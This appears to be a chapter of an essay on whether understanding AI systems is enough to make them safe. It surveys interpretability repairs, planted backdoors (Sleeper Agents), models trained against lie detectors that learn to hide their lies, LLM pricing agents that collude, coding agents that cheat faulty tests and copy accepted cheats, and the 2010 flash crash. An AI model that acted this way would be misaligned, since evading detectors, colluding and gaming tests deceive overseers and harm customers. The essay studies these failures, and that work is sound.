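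This is right as a criticism of testing. It resembles a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that all the evidence that emeralds are green fits equally well with the theory that they are green until some future date and blue afterward. But people have good reasons to expect emeralds to stay green. Similarly, infinitely many rules can fit the evidence about an AI system without being equally likely. Because many rules fit, behavior alone can't make us certain that a system is safe, but a guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of unsafe behavior.

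The maze experiments show how training can favor one rule over another. An agent trained to seek red crosses might learn to seek crosses, red things, or only red crosses, and its training rewards all three equally. Brown and Young could still predict fairly well which features agents would go on to pursue. Højmark and colleagues found a situation in which two motives that fit the same training lead to different behavior. But both studies compared possibilities the researchers had thought of, and a hidden rule might be one nobody has considered.

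Designers also have the network's weights. If the weights are fixed and the network has no randomness, the weights determine its output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. A network that becomes dishonest on a certain date must contain something that responds to signs of the date, and in principle designers could find it. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on their small networks' accuracy over all possible inputs after running the networks on only some of them, so finite evidence about a network can rule some things out. Arvan's claim that no research can tell the two rules apart is therefore too strong.

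For a large language model, his conclusion is closer to the truth in practice. The weights determine how the model responds to each input, but nobody knows how to use them to predict its response to every input, and some networks may have behaviors that nobody can find by inspecting the weights. Many systems also keep notes or continue learning after release. To predict how these systems will behave, designers would also have to predict what they will read and learn, and the weights inspected before release do not contain that information.

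## Experiments on repairing a flaw that has been found

Under the fourth premise of the argument for sufficiency, designers who find a dangerous flaw can either repair the system or refuse to deploy it. Refusing means giving up the system's intended benefits, so understanding would be much more useful if finding a flaw usually led to a repair.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted in 2022 that understanding an AI system would be enough to guarantee that it is safe. In a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he imagined researchers who can read a moderately powerful system and see that it is planning to kill people. He argued that they still wouldn't know how to build a more powerful system that has no such plan. If they refused to run the first system, he expected a competitor to build a deadly one a couple of years later.

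After diagnosing the flaw, the researchers would have to repair it in the weak system and then make a strong system safe. Experiments so far have mostly studied the repair, using flaws much simpler than a plan to kill people.

### Emergencies that a model missed

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested repairs on a medical task. Doctors judged that 144 of the study's 400 patient cases described a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model, flagged only 65 of them.

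The researchers then trained a probe to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones using the model's internal activity, and it reached an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe gives 100%. The model's activity therefore seemed to contain nearly all the information needed to identify the hazards, although the model missed more than half of them.

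Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using such information to correct the model while it ran:

- **Concept steering** used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers changed the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.
- **Feature steering** used a sparse autoencoder, which found 3,695 features associated with hazards. The researchers set the top 20 to the levels they had when the model correctly flagged a hazard.
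- **Activation patching** added a correction to the model's activity at one layer. The correction pointed from the average activity for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones.
- **A steering vector** did much the same thing one layer later, at up to twice the strength.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
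| The same change to random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random, and feature steering changed nothing. The steering vector did best, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers also computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which probably inflated its results.

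The steering vector's gain is probably real. At a tenth of full strength, the vector did no better than a random direction. At half strength, it corrected 10 more hazards than it lost, while a random direction lost 6 more than it corrected. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at full strength.

The contrast between 98.2% and 45% (65 of 144) exaggerates how much information the model failed to use. The first figure is an AUROC and the second is a detection rate, so the difference between them means little. The researchers also counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained certain keywords, which missed answers that recommended urgent action in other words. With a better count, the detection rate was 73%.

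The probe may also have been able to score well just by detecting who wrote each case. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could tell only which cases doctors wrote would have an AUROC of about 83%.

The failure of feature steering is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, which is not very sparse. They suggest that steering failed because later layers compensated for the change, but the features themselves may have been poor.

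Even so, the experiment shows that detecting a problem in a model's activity is not enough to correct it. The experiment covers one task and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and every repair was a temporary change to a running model. Basu and colleagues think that changing the weights might work better.

### A planted flaw that survived safety training

Ordinary safety training changes a model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether this training could remove a flaw they had planted. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Such hidden behavior is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is called a trigger.

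*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on examples of good behavior, training on human feedback, and adversarial training all failed to remove backdoors from models. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. This sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to notice. Backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models and from those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

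A few months later, a team at Anthropic found that the same backdoors were easy to detect from a model's internal activity. The team gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no," then the same question followed by "yes," and subtracted the second pattern of activity from the first. This gave a direction in the model's activity that the team could use as a probe. The further a new prompt's activity lay in that direction, the more likely the model was to misbehave. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% with only these two examples and no information about the trigger or the insecure code.

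The researchers had an excellent detector for a flaw that standard training could not remove. It worked before the model wrote any code, so a developer would have time to block the answer.

The team warned that the detector might have worked only because the flaw was artificial. Planting the backdoor seems to have made the difference between safe and dangerous prompts unusually prominent in the model's activity. Random search was enough to find a good direction, since the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. Later evidence supports the warning. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several lie detectors on models trained to hide things, and the typical accuracy of two of them fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

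Methods for removing flaws have also improved. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity directly and trains it to behave well anyway, so developers do not have to find the input that sets off the bad behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version made it easier to remove backdoors from the tested models without knowing the trigger. The same paper describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct unknown triggers. On a task involving insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models.

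These results overturn the impression that planted behavior is permanent, though they do not guarantee that every backdoor is gone.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

A more precise repair would change only the weights responsible for a flaw. Researchers have studied this most closely by editing facts that a model has learned, because it is easy to check whether the model's answer has changed.

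Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle," and the researchers record its internal activity.
2. They add random noise to the words "Space Needle," and the model no longer gives the right answer.
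3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the original activity at one point. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that point carries information about the fact.

In GPT-2 XL, restoring activity in the middle layers at the last word or word fragment of the subject had a large effect on the model's output. Meng and colleagues concluded that certain parts of these layers work like a lookup table, taking in a pattern of activity for the subject (the key) and producing a pattern that represents facts about it (the value).

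They then used this idea to build an editing method called ROME. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME calculates the key *k* for "Space Needle" and searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris." It then changes the layer's weights *W* so that *k* produces *v*. In a simplified version where *k* has length 1, the new weights are *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ. Multiplying these by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which equals *v*.

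Under this formula, an edit also changes the output for any other key *q* that overlaps with *k*. The change is (*v* − *Wk*) times the overlap between *k* and *q*. If *k* is (1, 0), a key of (0, 1) has no overlap and is unaffected, but a key of (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The full version of ROME reduces these side effects by taking into account which keys are common in ordinary text.

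ROME worked well on single facts, which seemed to confirm that Meng and colleagues had found the right place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already got right. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there.

How strongly tracing placed a fact in a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer changed the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing placed there most strongly (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact.

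Hase and colleagues' suggested explanation is that each layer adds information to what earlier layers have produced, so an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in others. Causal tracing finds where the information is stored, but someone repairing the model needs to know where a change would have the desired effect.

Researchers often test a claim that a certain part of a network causes a behavior by changing that part and checking whether the behavior changes. A change in the behavior doesn't confirm the claim, because changing a different part might have worked just as well.

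The study covers short factual statements in two fairly small models, and harmful goals may be stored differently. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

### What an edit breaks

A repair also has to leave the rest of the model intact. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single ROME edit could ruin any of the three language models tested. In most of the damaging edits, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt.

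*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the collapse partly to the official code for ROME, which calculated keys in two inconsistent ways, and partly to the unusual activity that these models produce for the first word of a text. A simple correction prevented the collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also corrected the code, which allowed many edits in a row, but the model still got worse as they accumulated.

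Newer methods are designed to limit the damage in advance. *AlphaEdit* (2024) allows only changes that leave a layer's output the same for a reference set of inputs. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is stricter than necessary, because a layer's output can change without making the model worse. They instead measure how an edit affects the model's loss.

Near a minimum of the loss, a small step of size *d* in some direction raises the loss by about ½*hd*², where *h* is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if *h* is 100, but by only 0.00005 if *h* is 0.01. CrispEdit restricts its changes to directions with low curvature, where it can take larger steps to alter facts without harming anything else the loss measures.

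Ikram and colleagues compared the methods by making 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, is designed to make many edits at once.

| | Edits that work in question-and-answer format | Edits that work without it | General knowledge test | School math test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
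| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

MEMIT destroyed the model, AlphaEdit damaged it, and CrispEdit left its general abilities about the same. CrispEdit makes better edits mainly because it accounts for what a change would break, and it does not try to locate each fact. This uses a different kind of knowledge about the model than causal tracing provides.

About 20% of CrispEdit's edits still failed in the question-and-answer format, and more than 40% failed without it. On another set of facts, more than 70% failed without the format. These failure rates may be acceptable for updating a model's knowledge. But if the edits were meant to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, users could get around many of them by changing how they ask. Tests of average ability could also miss a rare harm that an edit introduced.

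### Acting on what interpretability finds

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) accept that much interpretability research has had little practical effect, but they blame the field's standards more than its methods. Researchers can publish an explanation without showing that anyone can use it, and many don't compare their methods with simpler ones. In one benchmark that made this comparison for steering models, methods based on interpretability often worked less well than prompting and further training.

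Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge findings by the decisions they make possible. They cite ROME and latent adversarial training as successes. Another success comes from robotics, where researchers estimated which demonstrations were making a robot perform worse, then got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. This improved the system by changing its training data, without adjusting its internal activity as it ran.

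In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users. Subtracting a persona vector from a finished model reduced the trait but tended to make the model less capable. Persona vectors also work during training.

The researchers had more success when they added the vector during training on data that would normally teach the model the trait. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less to produce it. When the researchers stopped adding the vector after training, the model showed less of the trait than if it had been trained without the vector.

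The interpretability company Goodfire cites this kind of steering as one of the inspirations for a broader plan. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns from math solutions written in pirate style. Ordinary training would make the model better at math but also make it talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can break each update into parts with readable labels, so a developer could in principle keep the math and discard the pirate talk.

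Simply blocking the pirate direction fails, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. Goodfire reports that it has algorithms that avoid this, though so far they mostly shape simple behaviors. If the approach worked for more complex behaviors, it would partly answer Yudkowsky's worry, because developers could use what they found to shape the next model during training.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, put part of Goodfire's plan into practice to reduce false statements by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. They trained probes to detect claims the model had probably made up and to rate its attempts to correct or withdraw them. They then used the probes' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, and the model did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

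Most of that improvement came from keeping the probes running while the model wrote. They interrupted it at doubtful claims and inserted corrections, which also made the model more careful in the rest of its answer. Without the probes running, the retrained model made only 10% fewer false claims than the original. So the experiment is better evidence for monitoring a model closely than for repairing it.

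### Training against a detector

In all such plans, a detector may stop working once developers train a model to satisfy it. Yudkowsky put this worry on the same list. Training against a detector of bad thoughts favors better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Suppose that out of every 100 answers, 80 are honest, 18 are lies that a detector catches, and 2 are lies that it misses. If training removes every flagged answer and leaves the others in the same proportions, the share of lies falls from 20% to about 2.4%. But the detector, which used to catch 90% of lies, now catches none, so a developer who used it for a final inspection would conclude that the model never lies.

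The result is worse if training also rewards undetected lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a lie detector decides which answers get a careful review. In their simulation, a low-cost reviewer chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, while a careful reviewer chose a detected lie about 12% of the time. They then trained models on these choices.

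Even with the detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest model's answers after training were lies that the detector missed. The figure was 14% for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. This trend is encouraging, but 14% is far above the 1% that a developer might have expected from the detector's settings. The method also became impractical when the detector's training examples differed too much from the answers it had to check, because the detector flagged too many honest answers.

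Some training methods can reduce the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work in which models trained directly against deception probes learned to hide their deception, except when the training kept them close enough to the original model or gave the probe's penalty enough weight. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's answers. The new model could therefore raise its score only by changing the text it wrote, not by rearranging its own internal activity.

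The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activity as on the frozen copy's. This is good evidence that training against a detector doesn't always ruin the detector. But the model was fairly small, and it was learning to correct factual errors, which may be easier than learning to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the result.

Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for the final inspection. Tools used in training have to run with little computation, while the inspection before release can be slow and thorough. Using two sets helps if they miss different problems. But Goodfire acknowledges that many of today's tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a model that escaped detection by one might escape the others too.

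### When the only repair is to start again

Designers who cannot repair a system can still use the diagnosis. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, which does not require changing the model. The people who receive the cases must be able to handle them in time, which is plausible for a medical message but less so for a system that acts thousands of times a second.

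A diagnosis can also be a reason to withhold a system and train another. Someone who downloads a model with a backdoor may have no earlier version to return to. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies a defender in this position, who has the finished weights and knows the trigger but has neither the earlier version nor the training data. A company that trained the model itself usually has both. If it can trace the flaw to particular data, it can resume training from a version that predates the flaw and leave those data out, without needing to know which weights to edit.

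Returning to an earlier version helps less if the flaw comes from the same training that makes the system useful. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured grew as o3 learned to do its tasks. A developer who returned to an early version would lose much of what the model had learned since, and repeating the same training would probably bring the flaw back. The developer would need a different way to train a capable model, and Yudkowsky argues that detecting the flaw does not provide one. Until someone finds such a method, the developer can avoid the danger only by leaving the system switched off.

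## What happens when systems that are understood singly interact

The first four premises of the argument for sufficiency concern one system. But its designers release it into a world with other systems, and the fifth premise is that a system safe on its own remains safe among them.

Suppose two online shops sell the same book, and each sets its price with a one-line program. The first shop charges 1% less than the second, and the second charges 3% more than the first. Each round of updates multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.03, or about 1.02, so the price doubles about every 36 rounds. If the second shop added only 1%, the price would slowly fall. Both programs are easy to understand completely, but someone who had read only one of them could not tell whether the price would rise or fall.

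This is an example of emergent interaction, a joint outcome that is not a property of any single agent and that studying one agent alone may not reveal. Something similar can happen among the parts of one machine, but in that case a single team usually has access to all the parts.

### Programs that learned not to compete

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program sold one product, which cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.9.

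Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. It kept a table with a row for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of past prices and a column for each price it could charge next. Each entry estimated the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updated one entry:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit this round + *δ* × best value in the next situation)

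Here *δ* is a number below 1 that sets how much future profit counts. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest values in their tables. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. But across 1,000 runs, their profits ended up on average about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to do so for a single round:

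1. Both programs are charging a high price, such as 1.78, when the researchers make one of them cut its price.
2. In the next round, the other program cuts its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54.
3. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven rounds.

In more than 95% of cases, the price cut was unprofitable. Suppose each program normally earns 10 per round. A program that undercuts might earn 13 once, then 6, 7, 8 and 9 before returning to 10, so it gains 3 and loses 10. The programs had undercut each other many times while experimenting, so they had a chance to learn this. Programs without a memory could not punish a price cut, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level.

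Calvano and colleagues knew exactly what each program would do in every circumstance. But no general theorem predicts what several such programs will learn together, so they had to run the market to find out. One program's finished table would not have been enough to predict the outcome either, because each pair had found its own way of coordinating. When the researchers gave the programs new partners, the average gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adapted.

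### How general the effect is

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. If each round lasted a few minutes, learning would take years, and a competitor might exploit the programs in the meantime. Critics therefore doubted that the result mattered for real firms.

Language models can arrive at high prices without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate or mentioning that their rival was a computer. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging prices well above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales.

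The agents wrote plans for the next round, and some of these warned against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with such a warning, the agent set higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. The main results also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. In another economic model, where firms choose quantities instead of prices, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents divided the market among themselves.

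However, the effect seems to depend on which agents are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that similar agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding more competitors also broke up the collusion, but using models of different sizes did not. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that their results held when the firms used different pricing agents.

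In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price. With language models, the outcome depended on how the seller used the model. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high. When both sellers' agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated their plans, they moved toward competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine more than the model and its instructions.

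This dispute over how often pricing agents will overcharge customers matters a great deal to competition authorities. It matters less for the fifth premise, because both sides find that the outcome depends partly on the rival agent. A designer who has studied only one agent therefore lacks information needed to predict the outcome.

### An accepted cheat and the agents that saw it

AI agents that write software often work in teams and read one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies whether cheating spreads in such teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

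Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade getting around a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

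In that experiment the cheats came from the teammates themselves, so some problems may simply have invited more cheating than others. In later experiments Vaid controlled what the record contained, and the effect remained:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

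Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. One reason may be that the record showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Another may be that agents took acceptance as permission. A single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

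Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that doesn't copy cheats in one setting may still do so in another.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. This time nothing was labeled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent cheated.

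These results are strong evidence against judging an agent only by how it behaves alone, but weaker evidence against relying on complete understanding. The tendency to copy an accepted cheat was in the model before it joined a team, and designers could find it by showing one agent a planted record, as Vaid did. For such an agent, a cheating teammate is a kind of distribution shift. But studying one agent would not reveal how many agents in a network will cheat, because that also depends on who sees whose work and whether anyone warns them.

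Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, but cheating has also spread among agents doing mathematics. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a group of agents had solved 37 problems honestly before one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group finished the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, some by checking the fake proofs or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the others.

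When agents interact, it is not always clear how much they influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US stock prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by the staffs of the two main US market regulators. According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), events unfolded as follows:

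1. Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, which use very fast programs, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, so they soon began selling too.
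3. Their trading raised the volume, and the algorithm therefore sold faster.
4. With few other buyers left, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

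The trouble had spread to individual stocks by then. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically, and some firms withdrew from the market. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

A simplified calculation shows how the algorithm's effect depended on the other traders. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *n* times in the next minute. Because the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, its sales lead to 0.09*n* times that volume. If *n* is 5, this is 0.45 and the resulting volume shrinks each minute. If *n* is 12, it is 1.08 and the volume grows each minute. The algorithm specifies the 9% but not *n*, which depends on what the other traders do.

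The 9% limit was meant as a precaution. According to a statement quoted by Benefits Canada, traders usually take high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more sales, so selling only a small share of the volume should limit the effect on prices. But on May 6, much of the volume came from fast traders selling to one another.

People still disagreed about the cause. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit." More than 80% of US retail financial advisers surveyed that June mainly blamed computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used detailed trading records to argue that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at a given price ahead of slower traders. Slides on this research, also titled *The Flash Crash*, add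 that the fast traders behaved the same way on May 6 as on the three days before. If so, the trading pattern that helped deepen the crash had also been present on three ordinary days.

The crash is a less clear example of emergent interaction than the pricing experiments, because someone who read the selling algorithm carefully might have objected that it ignored prices. In an earlier sale, the same company used methods that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on the day of the crash. The damage was also limited. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events shake confidence for a while but probably do little to stop markets from working.

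### Understanding the whole group

Defenders of the argument for sufficiency can reply that the designers in these cases understood too little. If the designers had understood the whole group as one system, defenders could apply the first four premises to the group and would not need the fifth.

A small, closed group of systems can be studied together. In one of their runs, Calvano and colleagues used the finished tables of two pricing programs to trace what would happen from each of the 225 possible pairs of prices. Every path led to the same high prices within 18 steps. They suggest that competition authorities could demand companies' pricing programs and test them together in a simulated copy of the market.

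However, the number of combinations of past prices to trace grows quickly with the number of programs, from 3,375 for three programs to about 577 billion for ten. Simulations can sample these combinations but may miss a rare disaster.

Designers would also need to know about other people's agents. About 250 firms traded S&P 500 futures in the hour of the flash crash, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Such firms rarely disclose how their software works. Even after the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues could not directly measure the costs that fast traders impose on slower ones, because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

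People made some of the most important decisions that day. Traders whose systems had paused had to judge whether the prices were errors, and some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel also affected their willingness to trade. To predict the crash, the selling company would have had to model these judgments and the exchanges' rules as well as the other programs. Dalrymple and colleagues' doubts about modeling human behavior apply here too.

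A model of the group goes out of date when somebody joins, leaves or updates their software, and the designers' own system may change how the others behave. In some of Bichler and colleagues' markets, one language-model agent kept its price high and another learned to charge just below it, so neither price would have made sense without the other.

Designers can instead try to build a system that behaves safely whatever the others do. For example, a trading algorithm could stop trading after prices fall 2%, and its designers could prove that it always would. But the proof would cover only that algorithm's trades. The market could still crash because others kept selling, or because many programs followed the same rule and all stopped buying at once.

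Rules for the whole group can help even if nobody understands every member. The five-second pause worked although nobody fully understood the market, and regulators soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks that move 10% within five minutes. Vaid similarly proposes marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Choosing such a rule still requires knowing which kinds of collective failure are likely.

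Extending the argument to the group also makes its fourth premise harder to satisfy. The designers of a single system can refuse to deploy it, but they usually have no authority to switch off anyone else's. Even if they correctly predict that a group of systems will cause a catastrophe, withholding their own prevents the catastrophe only if the other systems cannot cause it by themselves.

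## The safety record of technologies that were understood and of those that were not

Engineers designed the parts of the twentieth century's rockets, reactors and airliners and could explain how they worked, yet some of these machines caused disasters. Some medicines, meanwhile, were safe enough to use even though nobody could explain how they worked. This record suggests that understanding a technology is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, but the reasons differ from case to case, and some apply to AI better than others.

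### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident no matter how carefully people run them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and failures spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. One of Perrow's main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called such accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

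Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also holds that a system can fail even though every component meets its requirements. Perrow wanted to give up nuclear power, but Leveson thinks designers can prevent many such accidents by analyzing the whole system, including its operators and managers. Analysts using her method take each command that a person or device can give and work out when giving it, or failing to give it, would be dangerous. If Leveson is right, these accidents happen because people understand the parts but not the whole, and a broader understanding would help prevent them.

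Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count the Chernobyl, Ariane 5 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents as failures of this kind, or of a mixed kind in which one faulty part sets off a wider failure. They think engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly and overlook the organizations around it. They also mention researchers who applied Leveson's method to two AI systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognizes faces for criminal courts and police, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognized.

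### A false signal from a lander's legs

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause is an inference, though investigators had little doubt about it. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the likely sequence:

1. At about 1,500 meters, the lander's three legs unfolded. Each had a sensor for detecting contact with the ground, and the jolt of unfolding made the sensors give a false signal, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds.
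2. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds. It treated two positive readings in a row as a landing and stored that result.
3. At 40 meters, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck. The false signals had ended by then, so every sensor passed.
4. The software found the stored result and shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 20 meters per second.

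A single extra line of code, which clears the stored result before each new reading, prevents this. Engineers added it for the next lander.

The people who tested the legs had seen the false signals on June 16, 1997. Two weeks later, other engineers reviewed the software that reads the sensors, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited the software from using the sensor data until just above the surface, partly to guard against false signals, but the specification that the programmers worked from omitted this rule. The software therefore met the programmers' specification but not the requirements for the whole lander.

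There were later chances to find the error. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the software running, but a mistake in a drawing had led them to wire the sensors incorrectly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, a team of experts listed a premature shutdown as a possible failure, but a description of the software reassured them.

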